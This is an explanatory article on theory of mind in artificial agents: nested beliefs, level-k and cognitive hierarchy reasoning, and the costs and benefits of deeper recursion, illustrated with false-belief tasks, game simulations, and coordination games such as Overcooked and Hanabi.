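# First-order and higher-order theory of mind in artificial agents, and what deeper recursion costs

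## What it means to reason about another agent's mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 article that asked whether chimpanzees have this ability, and psychologists soon asked the same about young children. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* gives the example of a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker can't see what she wants or thinks, but can explain the search by supposing that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in the purse.

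In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a person, a robot, or a program that bargains on someone's behalf. When agents affect one another's choices, each has to predict the others to respond well, which gives researchers a practical reason to study how agents reason about other minds. A program "believes" something only in the sense that it stores a description of how things might be, often as a set of probabilities, and acts on it. Zero-order agents don't model minds at all and treat other agents as part of the environment, like the weather.

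### The office key

Suppose Ann and Bob share an office and leave its key on a table. While Bob is out, Ann moves the key to a drawer. Bob sees her do it as he passes the window, but she does not notice him.

Suppose someone moves a key from a table to a drawer. Bob sees this, but Ann does not know that he did. Saying where the key is requires no reasoning about anyone's mind. Where Bob will look for it is a first-order question, since it concerns what an agent believes, wants or will do. He will look in the drawer because he saw the move. Where Ann expects Bob to look is a second-order question, since the answer depends on what Ann believes about Bob's belief. She expects him to look on the table because she thinks he last saw the key there.

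Only Ann's belief about what Bob thinks predicts whether she will phone him. She will probably call to tell him about the drawer, although he already knows. An observer who tracked only the key and Bob's belief would see no reason for the call. Bob can also use the second-order answer. If he works out what Ann thinks he thinks, he can message her first and save her the call.

The order depends on who is doing the reasoning. When Ann thinks "Bob believes the key is on the table", she is using first-order theory of mind. When Bob thinks "Ann believes that I believe the key is on the table", he is using second-order theory of mind about the same situation. In *Logic in the Lab*, Verbrugge (2013) describes zero-order reasoning as reasoning about facts about the world, and each higher order as modeling reasoning of the order below. Higher-order theory of mind means the second order and above.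 Beliefs are the usual example, but *ToMATO* (2025), a test for language models, also covers what one agent thinks another wants, feels, intends or knows.

The story has one weakness as a test, which is that "in the drawer" is the right answer both to the question about the key and to the question about Bob. A program with no notion of Bob's mind would therefore get the first-order question right by accident. And if someone wrongly answers "the drawer" when asked what Ann expects, nobody can tell whether they reported the facts or Bob's belief. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) uses a nearly identical story about a brother, a sister and some chocolate, and adopts a remedy from earlier research in which a third person moves the object again while both characters are away. In the office, a cleaner might put the key in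 a cupboard overnight. Now the key is in the cupboard, Bob will look in the drawer, and Ann expects him to look on the table. Because the three questions have different answers, a wrong answer shows how deep the reasoning went.

### False-belief tasks

Stories of this kind come from developmental psychology. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner showed children a character who puts an object in one place and leaves. The object is then moved, and the children had to point to where the character would look for it on returning. According to the abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds chose the original place in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Arslan and colleagues note that most three-year-olds give the object's real location, which is the zero-order answer, rather than guessing at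 random. Children typically pass this first-order task at around four. The exact age varies between communities, but the OECS entry reports the same shift from consistently wrong to consistently right answers worldwide.

Perner and Wimmer added a second-order task in 1985. *A Second Look at Second-Order Belief Attribution in Autism* (Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan, 1994) describes it. John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park. Each later learns that the van has gone to the church, but neither knows that the other has heard. Children are then asked where John thinks Mary will go to buy ice cream. They generally passed at six or seven. Reported ages vary, and the review *Children's understanding of second-order mental states* (2009) puts the first successes at about five or six, depending on the method.

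There are two explanations for why children pass second-order tasks a year or more after first-order ones. One is that they don't yet grasp that a belief can be about another belief. The other is that they do, but the longer story and more complicated question overload them. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan favour the second explanation. They cite an experiment in which almost half of a group of preschoolers, given a shorter, simpler task, answered a second-order question correctly and could justify the answer. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that children of this age cannot nest beliefs at all.

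Arslan and colleagues suggest instead that children choose the wrong strategy because they lack practice. They gave the three-location version to 72 children aged five and six, and only 17% of the answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% were first-order and 29% were zero-order, so most of the children who failed had stopped one level short. The finding is not settled, because another group's preliminary results had shown a majority of zero-order answers. Still, it distinguishes the ability to reason at a certain depth from the ability to recognise when a situation calls for it, and the designer of an artificial agent has to provide for both.

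### Policies, best responses and kinds of game

A policy specifies an action for every situation the agent might meet. A best response is the action that does best against a given prediction of what the others will do. Much of theory of mind in artificial agents consists of making that prediction. Rock-paper-scissors shows how the orders of theory of mind differ. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) use this example in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, for which they built simulated players of each order.

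Their zero-order player predicts the opponent's next move from its past moves. If the opponent has mostly played paper, it expects paper again and plays scissors. The first-order player puts itself in the opponent's position. If it has mostly played paper itself, it expects a zero-order opponent to play scissors, so it plays rock. The second-order player assumes that the opponent also puts itself in the other player's position. If the opponent has mostly played paper, the second-order player concludes that the opponent expects scissors and will play rock, so it plays paper. This nests one prediction inside another, whereas the office example nested one belief inside another. A second-order player also keeps the lower-order predictions, so it has three predictions of the same opponent, one from each order, and may find that a lower-order prediction works best against a simple opponent.

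Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player wins whatever the other loses. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average. To do better, a player must predict an opponent who is trying to be unpredictable. In a fully cooperative game, the players succeed or fail together, so nobody has a motive to mislead, and the difficulty is settling on the same plan. Many real situations mix the two. For example, a buyer and a seller both want a deal but disagree about the price.

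Second-order theory of mind can still be useful when agents share a goal. In *I Know You Don't Know I Know*, Grueneisen, Wyman and Tomasello (2015) tested this with 52 pairs of six-year-olds. Each pair faced four boxes of sweets, and a box opened only if both children put a ball into it. They could not talk or see each other's choice. Pictures showed four sweets in one box and two in each of the others. The experimenter then told the first child that the pictures were wrong and the four sweets were in a different box. The second child secretly watched this on a monitor outside.

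The first child should still pick the marked box, because the partner will presumably trust the picture. The second child's problem has the same structure as the office key example. Both children know where the four sweets are, and a child who reasons only that far will choose the better box and fail to coordinate with the partner. A child who adds "but my partner doesn't know that I know" will choose the marked box, and the pair will get its sweets. Among the second children, 46% chose the marked box, compared with 19% in a control condition where they could open a box alone. Among the first children, the figures were 56% and 8%. The second-order effect was weaker, and more than half of the second children chose wrong, but the extra level clearly changed what they should do.

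### Planning with a full or a partial view

Planning means choosing actions by considering what they will make possible later. It is simplest under full observation, when the agent can see everything relevant about the current situation before each move, as a chess player sees the board. Ann has only partial observation because she did not see who was at the window. She has to estimate how likely Bob is to know about the drawer and revise that estimate as evidence comes in. Some actions are then worth taking purely for the information they provide. For example, asking Bob "Do you know where the key is?" moves nothing in the office, but his answer can help Ann judge what he knows.

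The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard model of one agent planning in a world it cannot fully see. It specifies the possible states of the world, how actions change them, what the agent may observe and what rewards it receives. The agent acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. In an interactive POMDP, the belief also covers models of the other agents, and those models can contain their own beliefs, including some about the first agent.

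*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) applies this framework to a program that learns from a human teacher. The teacher knows a rule for sorting cards into two bins and teaches it by placing one card at a time, while the program comments on what it has understood so far. A zero-order learner tracks only the rule. The second-order learner also tracks what the teacher thinks it has learned, and points out when this differs from what it has learned. For example, it might say that the teacher seems to want it to know that shape matters, but that fill is still possible. In a study with 30 participants, teachers chose more informative cards with the second-order learner. The researchers found no significant difference in session length or teachers' confidence, which they attributed partly to the simplicity of the task.

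Callaghan and colleagues did not test a first-order learner. It would have modelled the teacher's belief about the rule, which is the same as the rule itself because the teacher knows it. Only the second level added anything, so the value of depth need not rise with each level. When they simulated a teacher without the reasoning biases they were studying, the zero-order and second-order learners produced almost the same sessions, because modelling someone's mistaken beliefs is useful only if that person has some.

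### How to measure the cost

Computer scientists measure the cost of a problem by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. Under linear growth, doubling the input doubles the work. De Weerd and colleagues' players add one model of the opponent per order, so the number of models grows linearly. Under exponential growth, each step multiplies the work. If an agent must consider three possible models of its partner, within each of them three possible models of itself, and so on, then ten levels produce 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, chains. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class, and nobody knows a fast general method for any such problem. Undecidable problems are worse, since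 no procedure gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. An algorithm can solve a fixed-parameter tractable problem efficiently, even for large inputs, if certain named quantities stay small. For example, a method might need 2<sup>*k*</sup> × *n* steps, where *n* is the input size and *k* is some other feature of the problem. With *k* at 5 and *n* at a million, it needs 32 million steps, which a computer can do easily. With *k* at 50, it is impractical even for small inputs. The depth of nesting is an obvious candidate for *k*, but researchers must prove for each kind of problem whether keeping it small is enough.

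Planning with an ordinary POMDP is already intractable in general, and the nested beliefs in interactive POMDPs make it harder. Callaghan and colleagues avoided this by using the interactive POMDP framework only to track beliefs, leaving out the search for an optimal plan, which is the most computationally demanding part.

Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) argue in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* that people rely on habits and scripts until something goes wrong, because advanced theory of mind takes effort and makes mistakes more likely. They note that someone who opens a door for a colleague may have considered what the colleague wants or may be acting out of habit, and that an onlooker could not tell which. A designer could likewise give an agent a good rule of thumb instead of a model of minds, if the rule leads to the same actions.

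The usefulness of another level of reasoning can therefore be out of proportion to the computation it requires. Bob's second-order thought about the key changes what he should do and takes him only a moment. In other cases, another level may require a prohibitive amount of computation without changing the best action, or it may determine the best action but require more computation than the agent can do. For any agent and task, we need to find out when another level changes the right action and how much computation that level requires.

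## Counting levels of belief and levels of prediction

Researchers use the word "order" for two different counts. One is the number of beliefs nested inside each other, as in the story of the office key. The other is the number of times an agent works out its best response to someone else's best response, as in rock-paper-scissors. The two counts usually rise together, but they don't always start from the same number, and sometimes one rises without the other. A claim that people or programs reason "two levels deep" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which count it uses.

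### Nested beliefs

Logicians write "agent *a* believes that *p*" as *B<sub>a</sub> p*, where *p* is any statement. If *p* is "the key is on the table", then *B*<sub>Bob</sub> *p* means that Bob believes the key is on the table, and *B*<sub>Ann</sub> *B*<sub>Bob</sub> *p* means that Ann believes that Bob believes it. Modal depth is the number of these operators nested inside one another. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) defines it with four rules. A plain statement of fact has depth 0. Adding "not" leaves the depth unchanged. Two statements joined by "and" have the depth of the deeper one. Adding "*a* believes that" raises the depth by 1.

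Under the rule for "and", adding more beliefs of the same depth does not increase a statement's depth. A list of what each of twenty colleagues believes about the key has depth 1, although it takes a lot of memory.

Van de Pol and colleagues call modal depth "the order parameter". They measure it on the statement an observer has to judge and leave out the observer's own belief. By this count, Ann's thought "Bob believes the key is on the table" has depth 1, which matches first-order theory of mind. An outside description of Ann, "Ann believes that Bob believes the key is on the table", has depth 2. Both counts are correct, but mixing them produces an off-by-one error.

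Standard logics of knowledge let agents reason to any depth. In *Depth-bounded epistemic logic*, Arthaud and Rinard (2023) instead give each agent its own maximum depth. An agent can know a statement only if the agent's depth is at least the statement's modal depth, so an agent of depth 0 can know where the key is but not what Bob knows about it.

Arthaud and Rinard apply this logic to a classic puzzle in which some children have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees the others' foreheads but not their own. An adult announces that at least one child is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether anyone knows their own state. Suppose only Ann and Bob are muddy, and nobody answers the first time. Ann can see that Bob is muddy. If she were clean, Bob would have seen no other muddy child and known that he was muddy. He didn't answer, so Ann concludes that she is muddy too. This takes one level of reasoning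 about another mind. Arthaud and Rinard prove that with *k* muddy children, a child who solves the puzzle must have a depth of at least *k* − 1 and must know that it has this depth.

### Nested predictions

Level-*k* reasoning starts from a simple strategy called level 0, often random choice. Level 1 is the best response to level 0, level 2 is the best response to level 1, and so on:

strategy of level *k* = best response to the strategy of level *k* − 1

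A common illustration is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random choices average 50. In a large group, a level-1 player therefore picks about 33, a level-2 player 22 and a level-3 player 15. If the reasoning continues without end, it reaches 0, the choice game theory predicts for perfectly rational players who all expect each other to be rational. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) reports that the group average in experiments is typically between 20 and 35.

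A level-*k* player assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below. In the cognitive hierarchy model that Camerer and colleagues propose, a player instead expects a mixture of all the lower levels, which they call steps. The share of the population at step *k* follows a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average number of steps, τ:

*f*(*k*) = *e*<sup>−τ</sup> τ<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

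Players at step *k* know the relative shares of the steps below them but don't realise that anyone else thinks as far as they do. They therefore believe that the share of players at a lower step *h* is

*g<sub>k</sub>*(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)]

If τ is 1.5, about 22% of players are at step 0, 33% at step 1, 25% at step 2 and 19% at higher steps. A step-2 player assumes that everyone else is at step 0 or step 1, so it believes that 40% of players pick randomly and 60% are at step 1. It therefore expects an average of 40 and picks 27, whereas a level-2 player would pick 22. A step-3 player picks 24, whereas a level-3 player would pick 15.

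The gap between successive steps shrinks because deep thinkers are rare. At high enough steps, neighbouring players have almost the same beliefs, make the same choices and earn the same, so further thinking gains them nothing. In the level-*k* model, by contrast, beliefs become less accurate as *k* rises. A level-10 player, for example, assumes that all the other players are at level 9, when almost none are.

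Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately for about 60 games of several kinds. The median was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.98 to 2.21. They suggest 1.5 as a working value for new games. This is a population average, so individuals can reason more deeply. In the number-picking game, the estimate was 1.1 for a group of eighty-year-olds, 3.0 for students at Caltech and 3.7 for game theorists. In a variant with a different equilibrium, the estimate roughly doubled when the prize rose from $1 to $4 per person per round. People's depth of reasoning thus seems to depend partly on their training and on what they stand to gain.

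### What is new at second order

A first-order player of rock-paper-scissors already considers what its opponent expects it to do, but it assumes the opponent bases that expectation only on the player's past moves. A second-order player assumes that the opponent credits it with beliefs and a goal. It must therefore represent the opponent's model of its mind, and it can compare that model with what it actually believes. Bob makes this comparison in the office, and he messages Ann because he finds a mismatch.

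Ann's model of Bob may be wrong, and Bob can use this, but he may also be wrong about what her model contains. If she did notice him at the window, she doesn't have the false belief that his message is meant to correct.

A logic that describes mistakes about what other agents think needs "believes" rather than "knows". In standard logics of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true. If Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob knows that *p*, then Ann does know that Bob knows it, Bob does know it, and *p* is true, so neither of them can be mistaken about these things. If Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob believes the key is on the table, nothing follows about where the key is, or even about where Bob thinks it is. Van de Pol and colleagues chose a logic of belief for their theory-of-mind model so that both observers and the agents they watch could be wrong.

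### An agent that weighs several orders

The simulated players of de Weerd and colleagues predict an opponent by taking its place and running their own decision procedure from there. Each player stores a set of probabilities for each order of theory of mind rather than committing to one order. The zero-order set covers what the opponent will play, the first-order set covers what the opponent expects the player to play, and the second-order set covers what the opponent thinks the player expects the opponent to play.

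For example, a first-order player might give its opponent a 50% chance of playing rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. Based on these zero-order beliefs alone, the player's best move is paper. It also thinks the opponent expects it to play rock 40% of the time, paper 50% and scissors 10%. Given that expectation, the opponent's best reply is paper, with an average payoff of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for scissors and −0.4 for rock. First-order reasoning therefore predicts that the opponent will play paper, while the zero-order beliefs make rock the most likely move.

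The player resolves the conflict with a number between 0 and 1, its confidence in first-order reasoning. If this is 0.9, the player multiplies each zero-order probability by 0.1, then adds 0.9 to the probability of paper. The combined prediction is 5% rock, 93% paper and 2% scissors, so the player chooses scissors. A second-order player goes through the same stages, then runs the entire first-order procedure from the opponent's side, assuming that the opponent's confidence is 0.8. It blends in the resulting prediction according to a separate confidence in second-order reasoning.

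Confidence starts at zero against an unfamiliar opponent and changes after every round. The size of the change depends on the learning speed λ, which also ranges from 0 (the player never learns) to 1 (the player considers only the last round). A wrong prediction multiplies the confidence *c* by 1 − λ, and a correct one changes it to (1 − λ)*c* + λ. If λ is 0.6 and the opponent plays paper as predicted, the player's confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.96. The probabilities change in the same way, so the zero-order chance of paper rises from 30% to 72%.

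Each player assumes that its opponent learns as fast as it does, instead of estimating the opponent's learning speed, so the beliefs it attributes to the opponent generally differ from the opponent's real ones. Confidence partly makes up for this, because it depends on whether the player's predictions come true. A player can therefore do well with an inaccurate model of its opponent, provided that the model leads to the right move.

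### Converting between numbering schemes

A level-1 player expects random play and responds to it. It attributes no beliefs to anyone, so by the definitions used here it is a zero-order agent, like de Weerd and colleagues' player that only counts past moves. Interactive POMDPs start numbering at a different point from level-*k* theory. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes the agents at the bottom of that framework as solving an ordinary POMDP and treating everyone else as noise. Such a "level 0" agent already chooses the best plan it can, so it corresponds to level 1 in level-*k* theory.

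| What the agent does | Order of theory of mind | Level-*k* or cognitive hierarchy | Interactive POMDP | Modal depth of what it reasons about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random or by a fixed rule, predicting nothing | 0 | 0 | No level of its own | None |
| Best-responds to others as noise or habit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-responds to an agent that treats it as noise or habit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
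| Best-responds to an agent that uses first-order theory of mind about it | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The table gives the highest level each agent uses. Cognitive hierarchy players and de Weerd and colleagues' players also keep the lower ones.

In the table's terms, 1.5 steps is halfway between zero-order and first-order theory of mind. Albrecht and Stone describe it as reasoning "one or two levels down the recursion", which is easy to mistake for first or second order. With τ at 1.5, the model puts 44% of players at step 2 or above, where they reason about someone else's reasoning, and only 19% at step 3 or above, which corresponds to second order or above.

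### When the count is misleading

Suppose a colleague, Carol, has watched the whole episode with the key. She thinks, "Ann believes that Bob believes the key is on the table." That statement has depth 2, because modal depth counts operators regardless of who the agents are. It is also second-order theory of mind, since Carol is reasoning about what Ann believes about someone's mental state. But Carol is not in the chain herself. Bob can check Ann's picture of him against his own belief, while Carol has to infer both Ann's picture and Bob's belief. False-belief stories usually put the person being tested in Carol's position, and two-player games put them in Bob's, so success at one is only indirect evidence of ability at the other.

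Modal depth can also rise without involving another mind. "Bob knows that Bob knows where the key is" has depth 2. In Arthaud and Rinard's logic, Bob needs an extra level of depth to know this about himself but learns nothing about Ann from it. To get the order of theory of mind from a chain of operators, we should count only the points where the chain passes to a different agent.

Working backwards from behaviour to a player's order is harder, because players at different orders often choose the same action. Camerer and colleagues analyse a game in which each player chooses between a risky and a safe action. The risky action yields 1 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the safe action always yields 0.3. With two players, a step-1 player expects the other to choose at random, so the risky action is worth 0.5 on average and is the better choice. A step-2 player expects the other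 either to choose at random or to take the risky action, which makes the risky action better still. Players at every higher step also choose it. With three players, the chance that two random players both take the risk is only 0.25, so players at step 1 and every higher step choose the safe action.

The same thing happens whenever some step reaches a pure equilibrium, a fixed choice that is a best response to itself. That choice is then a best response to players at lower steps and to players who make the same choice, and so to any mixture of the two groups. In such a game, an observer can't tell a step 1 player from a step 10 player, and the player would gain nothing from the nine extra steps.

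The problem in rock-paper-scissors is that the levels' choices repeat. If level 0 always plays rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock again. De Weerd and colleagues also used a version with five actions, each beaten by exactly one other, in which the choices repeat after five levels. Their players become more confident in a higher order of reasoning only when it predicts correctly and the lower orders don't, which makes them less likely to overestimate their opponents. For example, if first-order and second-order reasoning both correctly predict paper, only confidence in first-order reasoning goes up.

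Noise can also make a player's depth hard to infer. Someone who picks 27 in the number game might be a step-2 player, or a step-1 player who aimed at 33 and miscalculated. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) shows that the cognitive hierarchy model is a special case of a broader model in which people choose better-paying actions more often but not always, and underestimate how well others respond to payoffs. It also reports experiments with significant evidence of such noisy choice and, in some games, of the underestimation. An estimate of depth that assumes exact best responses may therefore partly reflect this noise.

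A simple rule can also imitate second-order reasoning. In rock-paper-scissors, the second-order player always chooses the opponent's usual move, so it plays paper against an opponent who mostly plays paper. A zero-order program that only copies the opponent's most common move would play the same way, without representing any beliefs and with much less computation.

The five-action game distinguishes the second-order player from the copying program. Metal beats wood, fire beats metal and water beats fire. Against an opponent who mostly plays wood, the second-order player reasons that the opponent expects metal and will play fire, so it plays water and wins if the prediction is right. The copying program plays wood, which only ties with fire. With enough practice, an agent could replace copying with another rule that suits the new game, so a convincing test has to use situations the agent has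 not practised.

Studies of animals and tests of language models face the same difficulty. De Weerd and colleagues note that critics explain apparent theory of mind in animals by past experience and simple mechanisms such as stress. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) cites results suggesting that a system may be able to solve current benchmarks without simulating mental states.

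Cuzzolin's June 2026 paper defines machine theory of mind as learning a mapping from an agent and its environment to a model of that agent. The model takes a situation and produces "insights", such as the agent's intention, its likely next decision or its emotional state. Cuzzolin calls depth of recursion the main characteristic of theory of mind, and one of the paper's eight principles covers higher-order reasoning, but neither of the paper's two formal definitions includes a number for depth. A system that reports only what Bob wants fits the mapping as well as one that reports what Bob thinks Ann believes about him. Anyone who uses the definition to compare systems has to add depth separately, by specifying which nested beliefs the insights must include.

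## How many levels agents with a shared goal need

When agents share a goal, how much theory of mind they need depends on why their partners act as they do. Suppose Bob walks to the drawer because he wants the key. First-order theory of mind is enough for Ann to predict this and plan around it, because she only has to consider what he believes and wants, not what he expects of her. Now suppose Bob leaves the key on Ann's keyboard when he goes home, so that she will realise it is her turn to lock up. To understand why he put it there, Ann has to consider what he thought she would make of it, which requires second-order theory of mind.

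This suggests the testable hypothesis that one level should be enough as long as the partner's behaviour does not depend on what it expects of the agent. A second level should start to matter when the partner chooses actions based on how the agent will interpret them.

### Reading one word

A small word game shows how much the second level can add. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced this kind of model in 2012. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a hierarchy of speakers and listeners in which the bottom listener takes words literally.

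There are three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind, each equally likely, and says one true word about it, "blue". The listener has to pick out the object.

A literal listener rules out the green square and gives the two blue objects a probability of 1/2 each.

A speaker who models this listener favours words that make the right choice more likely. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each give the listener a 1/2 chance of choosing correctly, so the speaker uses each half the time. For the blue circle, "blue" gives a 1/2 chance and "circle" guarantees the right choice. If the speaker chooses words in proportion to these chances, the speaker says "circle" 2/3 of the time and "blue" 1/3 of the time.

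A listener who models this speaker compares how often each object leads to the word "blue":

P(blue square | "blue") = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6

P(blue circle | "blue") = (1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4

The listener reasons that a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". This reasoning is second-order because it concerns what the speaker thinks the listener will take a word to mean. The shift is small, from 0.5 to 0.6. Across all objects and words, a literal listener picks the right object 72% of the time with this speaker, and the second-order listener 78%.

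The gain is small because this speaker still says "blue" for the circle a third of the time. If the speaker always chose the most informative word, "blue" could only mean the square, and the second level would raise the success rate from 83% to 100%. If the speaker picked true words at random, both listeners would succeed two-thirds of the time. The value of the second level therefore depends on how consistently the speaker chooses words with the listener in mind.

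### Making up a code

In the word game, "blue" has a meaning before anyone plays. To study signals with no prior meaning, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated pairs of agents in *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*. The agents, a Sender and a Receiver, each start with a token in the centre of a 3 × 3 grid, with tiles numbered 1 to 9 from the top left. Only the Sender knows where both tokens should end up. It moves first, and its route is the only message the Receiver gets. The Receiver then picks a tile. Both learn whether they succeeded, but a Receiver that guessed wrong does not find out which tile was right.

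Zero-order agents easily draw conflicting conclusions from a failed attempt. Suppose the Sender moves right, up, left and left to direct the Receiver to tile 3, but the Receiver goes to tile 6. The Sender doesn't consider the Receiver's beliefs or goals, so it concludes that this route produces tile 6, while the Receiver concludes that the route means any tile except 6. When the Sender later repeats the route to request tile 6, the Receiver goes elsewhere. A first-order Receiver works out that the Sender now associates the route with tile 6, so it goes there the next time.

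The table gives the average number of failed trials before a pair succeeded with all 56 goal layouts. Senders prefer short routes in one version and short routes that pass through the Receiver's goal in the other, which is closer to what people do.

| Sender's preference | Sender's highest order | Zero-order Receiver | First-order Receiver | Second-order Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short routes | 0 | 771.3 | 49.4 | 290.3 |
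| Short routes | 1 | 220.6 | 139.1 | 107.5 |
| Short routes | 2 | 258.3 | 51.6 | 144.2 |
| Short routes through the Receiver's goal | 0 | 776.4 | 6.8 | 108.9 |
| Short routes through the Receiver's goal | 1 | 224.8 | 84.6 | 12.9 |
| Short routes through the Receiver's goal | 2 | 249.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first level of theory of mind matters most, and it matters more for the Receiver than for the Sender. With short routes, pairing a first-order Receiver with a zero-order Sender cuts failures from 771 to 49. Pairing a first-order Sender with a zero-order Receiver cuts them only to 221, about what guessing would produce. Two first-order agents fail 139 times because each adapts as if its partner were zero-order, so a Sender with a first-order Receiver does better without theory of mind.

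Second-order theory of mind helps a Sender paired with a first-order Receiver only when routes pass through the goal. A first-order Receiver that sees right, up, left, left can narrow its goal down to tile 3 or tile 6. It rules out tile 2, which the route also crosses, because a Sender that meant tile 2 would have taken the shorter route up and left. A second-order Sender foresees the ambiguity and goes up, right, left, left, which leaves only tile 3. It never fails with this Receiver, whereas a zero-order Sender fails 6.8 times. When Senders prefer short routes instead, the second-order Sender can't rely on routes passing through the goal and does slightly worse than the zero-order one.

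The perfect score depends on all the simulated Senders and Receivers having the same taste in routes, since each agent puts itself in the other's place, as in the rock-paper-scissors simulations. Real partners may have different tastes. De Weerd and colleagues also expect theory of mind to matter only while a pair is settling on a code, since afterwards both agents do best by sticking to it.

These results fit the condition, with one refinement. A partner that signals deliberately calls for a second level only when it reasons about how signals are interpreted. The second-order Sender benefits because a first-order Receiver's choice depends on what the Receiver thinks a Sender would do. The zero-order Sender also chooses routes for their effect on the Receiver, but it has only learned which route gets which response. A first-order Receiver understands this Sender well enough, because it needs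 to model what the Sender expects it to do but not what the Sender thinks it believes.

### Dividing up the work

In many shared tasks, agents don't send messages, and the difficulty is to avoid duplicating work. *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (Lim, Tio and Ong, 2020) studies this in a game based on the video game Overcooked, in which cooks fetch, chop and cook onions, then serve the soup. The zero-order agent favours nearby tasks with a high reward. The first-order agent also infers from its partner's last move which task the partner is heading for. If the partner is better placed to do the task the agent had in mind, the agent picks another. It does not consider that the partner might be modelling it in return.

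In the experiment, 111 participants played in five kitchens with one of the agents or with another person. People scored about 122 points more with a first-order agent than with a zero-order one. When the agents played without people, two zero-order agents averaged roughly 490 points across the kitchens. Replacing one of them with a first-order agent added 27 points, and replacing the other added a further 61. The advantage was largest in kitchens where the tasks were far apart, since a wasted trip takes longer there.

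Two first-order agents work well together here, even though each has an incomplete model of the other, because they compare the same distances and so agree on who is closer. Lim and colleagues point out that the decision reduces to a rule of thumb that an agent should leave it to its partner if the partner is closer. Pairs of people still scored highest, and some of them passed onions across the chopping board, a strategy that none of the agents could have learned. The researchers did not build a second-order agent, so their results do not show whether one would have narrowed the gap between agents and people.

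*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) describes a later planner that represents the partner's beliefs explicitly. In active inference, agents choose actions that they expect to bring about preferred observations and reduce uncertainty. The paper's first-order agent stores its own beliefs separately from those it attributes to its partner. At each step of its plan, it predicts the partner's likely action, considers its own options given that prediction, and updates both sets of beliefs with what each agent would then see.

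Two tests on a 3 × 3 grid paired a first-order agent with a zero-order partner. In the first, the agents start in opposite corners and have to swap places. Two zero-order agents both head for the centre, collide and get stuck. The first-order agent expects its partner to take the centre and goes around. In the second, both agents know about one apple, and other apples may have appeared elsewhere. Two zero-order agents go for the same apple, and one gets nothing. The first-order agent leaves that apple to its partner, searches another tile and finds an apple there.

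Pitliya and colleagues conclude that first-order theory of mind was enough for these tasks. The design made this likely, because the partner had no model of the agent for a second level to represent. The agent also knew its partner's goals in advance, and the paper presents illustrative runs without averages over many trials. The runs show that one level can prevent collisions and duplicated effort, but they leave open what would happen if both agents expected the other to take the centre.

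### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a stack of each colour in ascending order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in a partner's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, and each discard recovers one. The maximum score is 25. The game ends if the team misplays three cards, and in most of the research the team then scores zero.

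Because hints are so few, players have to infer more from them than they literally state. If two partners only name a card's colour when the card is playable, "green" also means "play this". A program that learns by playing with itself easily picks up such conventions, but they tend to be arbitrary. Hu and colleagues report that one such program averaged 23.97 points with itself and 2.52 with separately trained versions of itself. Researchers therefore look for training methods that help separately trained programs play compatibly, and two of these methods build up levels of reasoning.

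The first is level-*k* reasoning, with random legal moves as level 0 and each higher level trained by trial and error. *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports an unsuccessful attempt at this in Hanabi. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got it to work by changing the training schedule. When they trained one level for 24 hours, froze it and moved on to the next, level 5 scored 22.77 with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other training runs, because it had learned one partner's quirks. When they trained all the levels at the same time, level 5 scored 23.47 with its training partner and 23.16 with the others. A partner that keeps changing is harder to memorize, so the level above relies more on what hints literally reveal.

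In off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues developed, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a simpler agent had made them, but expects the partner to play as well as it does from then on. At level 1, the simpler agent moves at random. If a random player says that a card is green, the agent can infer only that the card is green, so a level-1 agent uses only literal information. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them, and so on. In theory, each level has a single solution, so agents trained separately at the same level should end up playing the same way.

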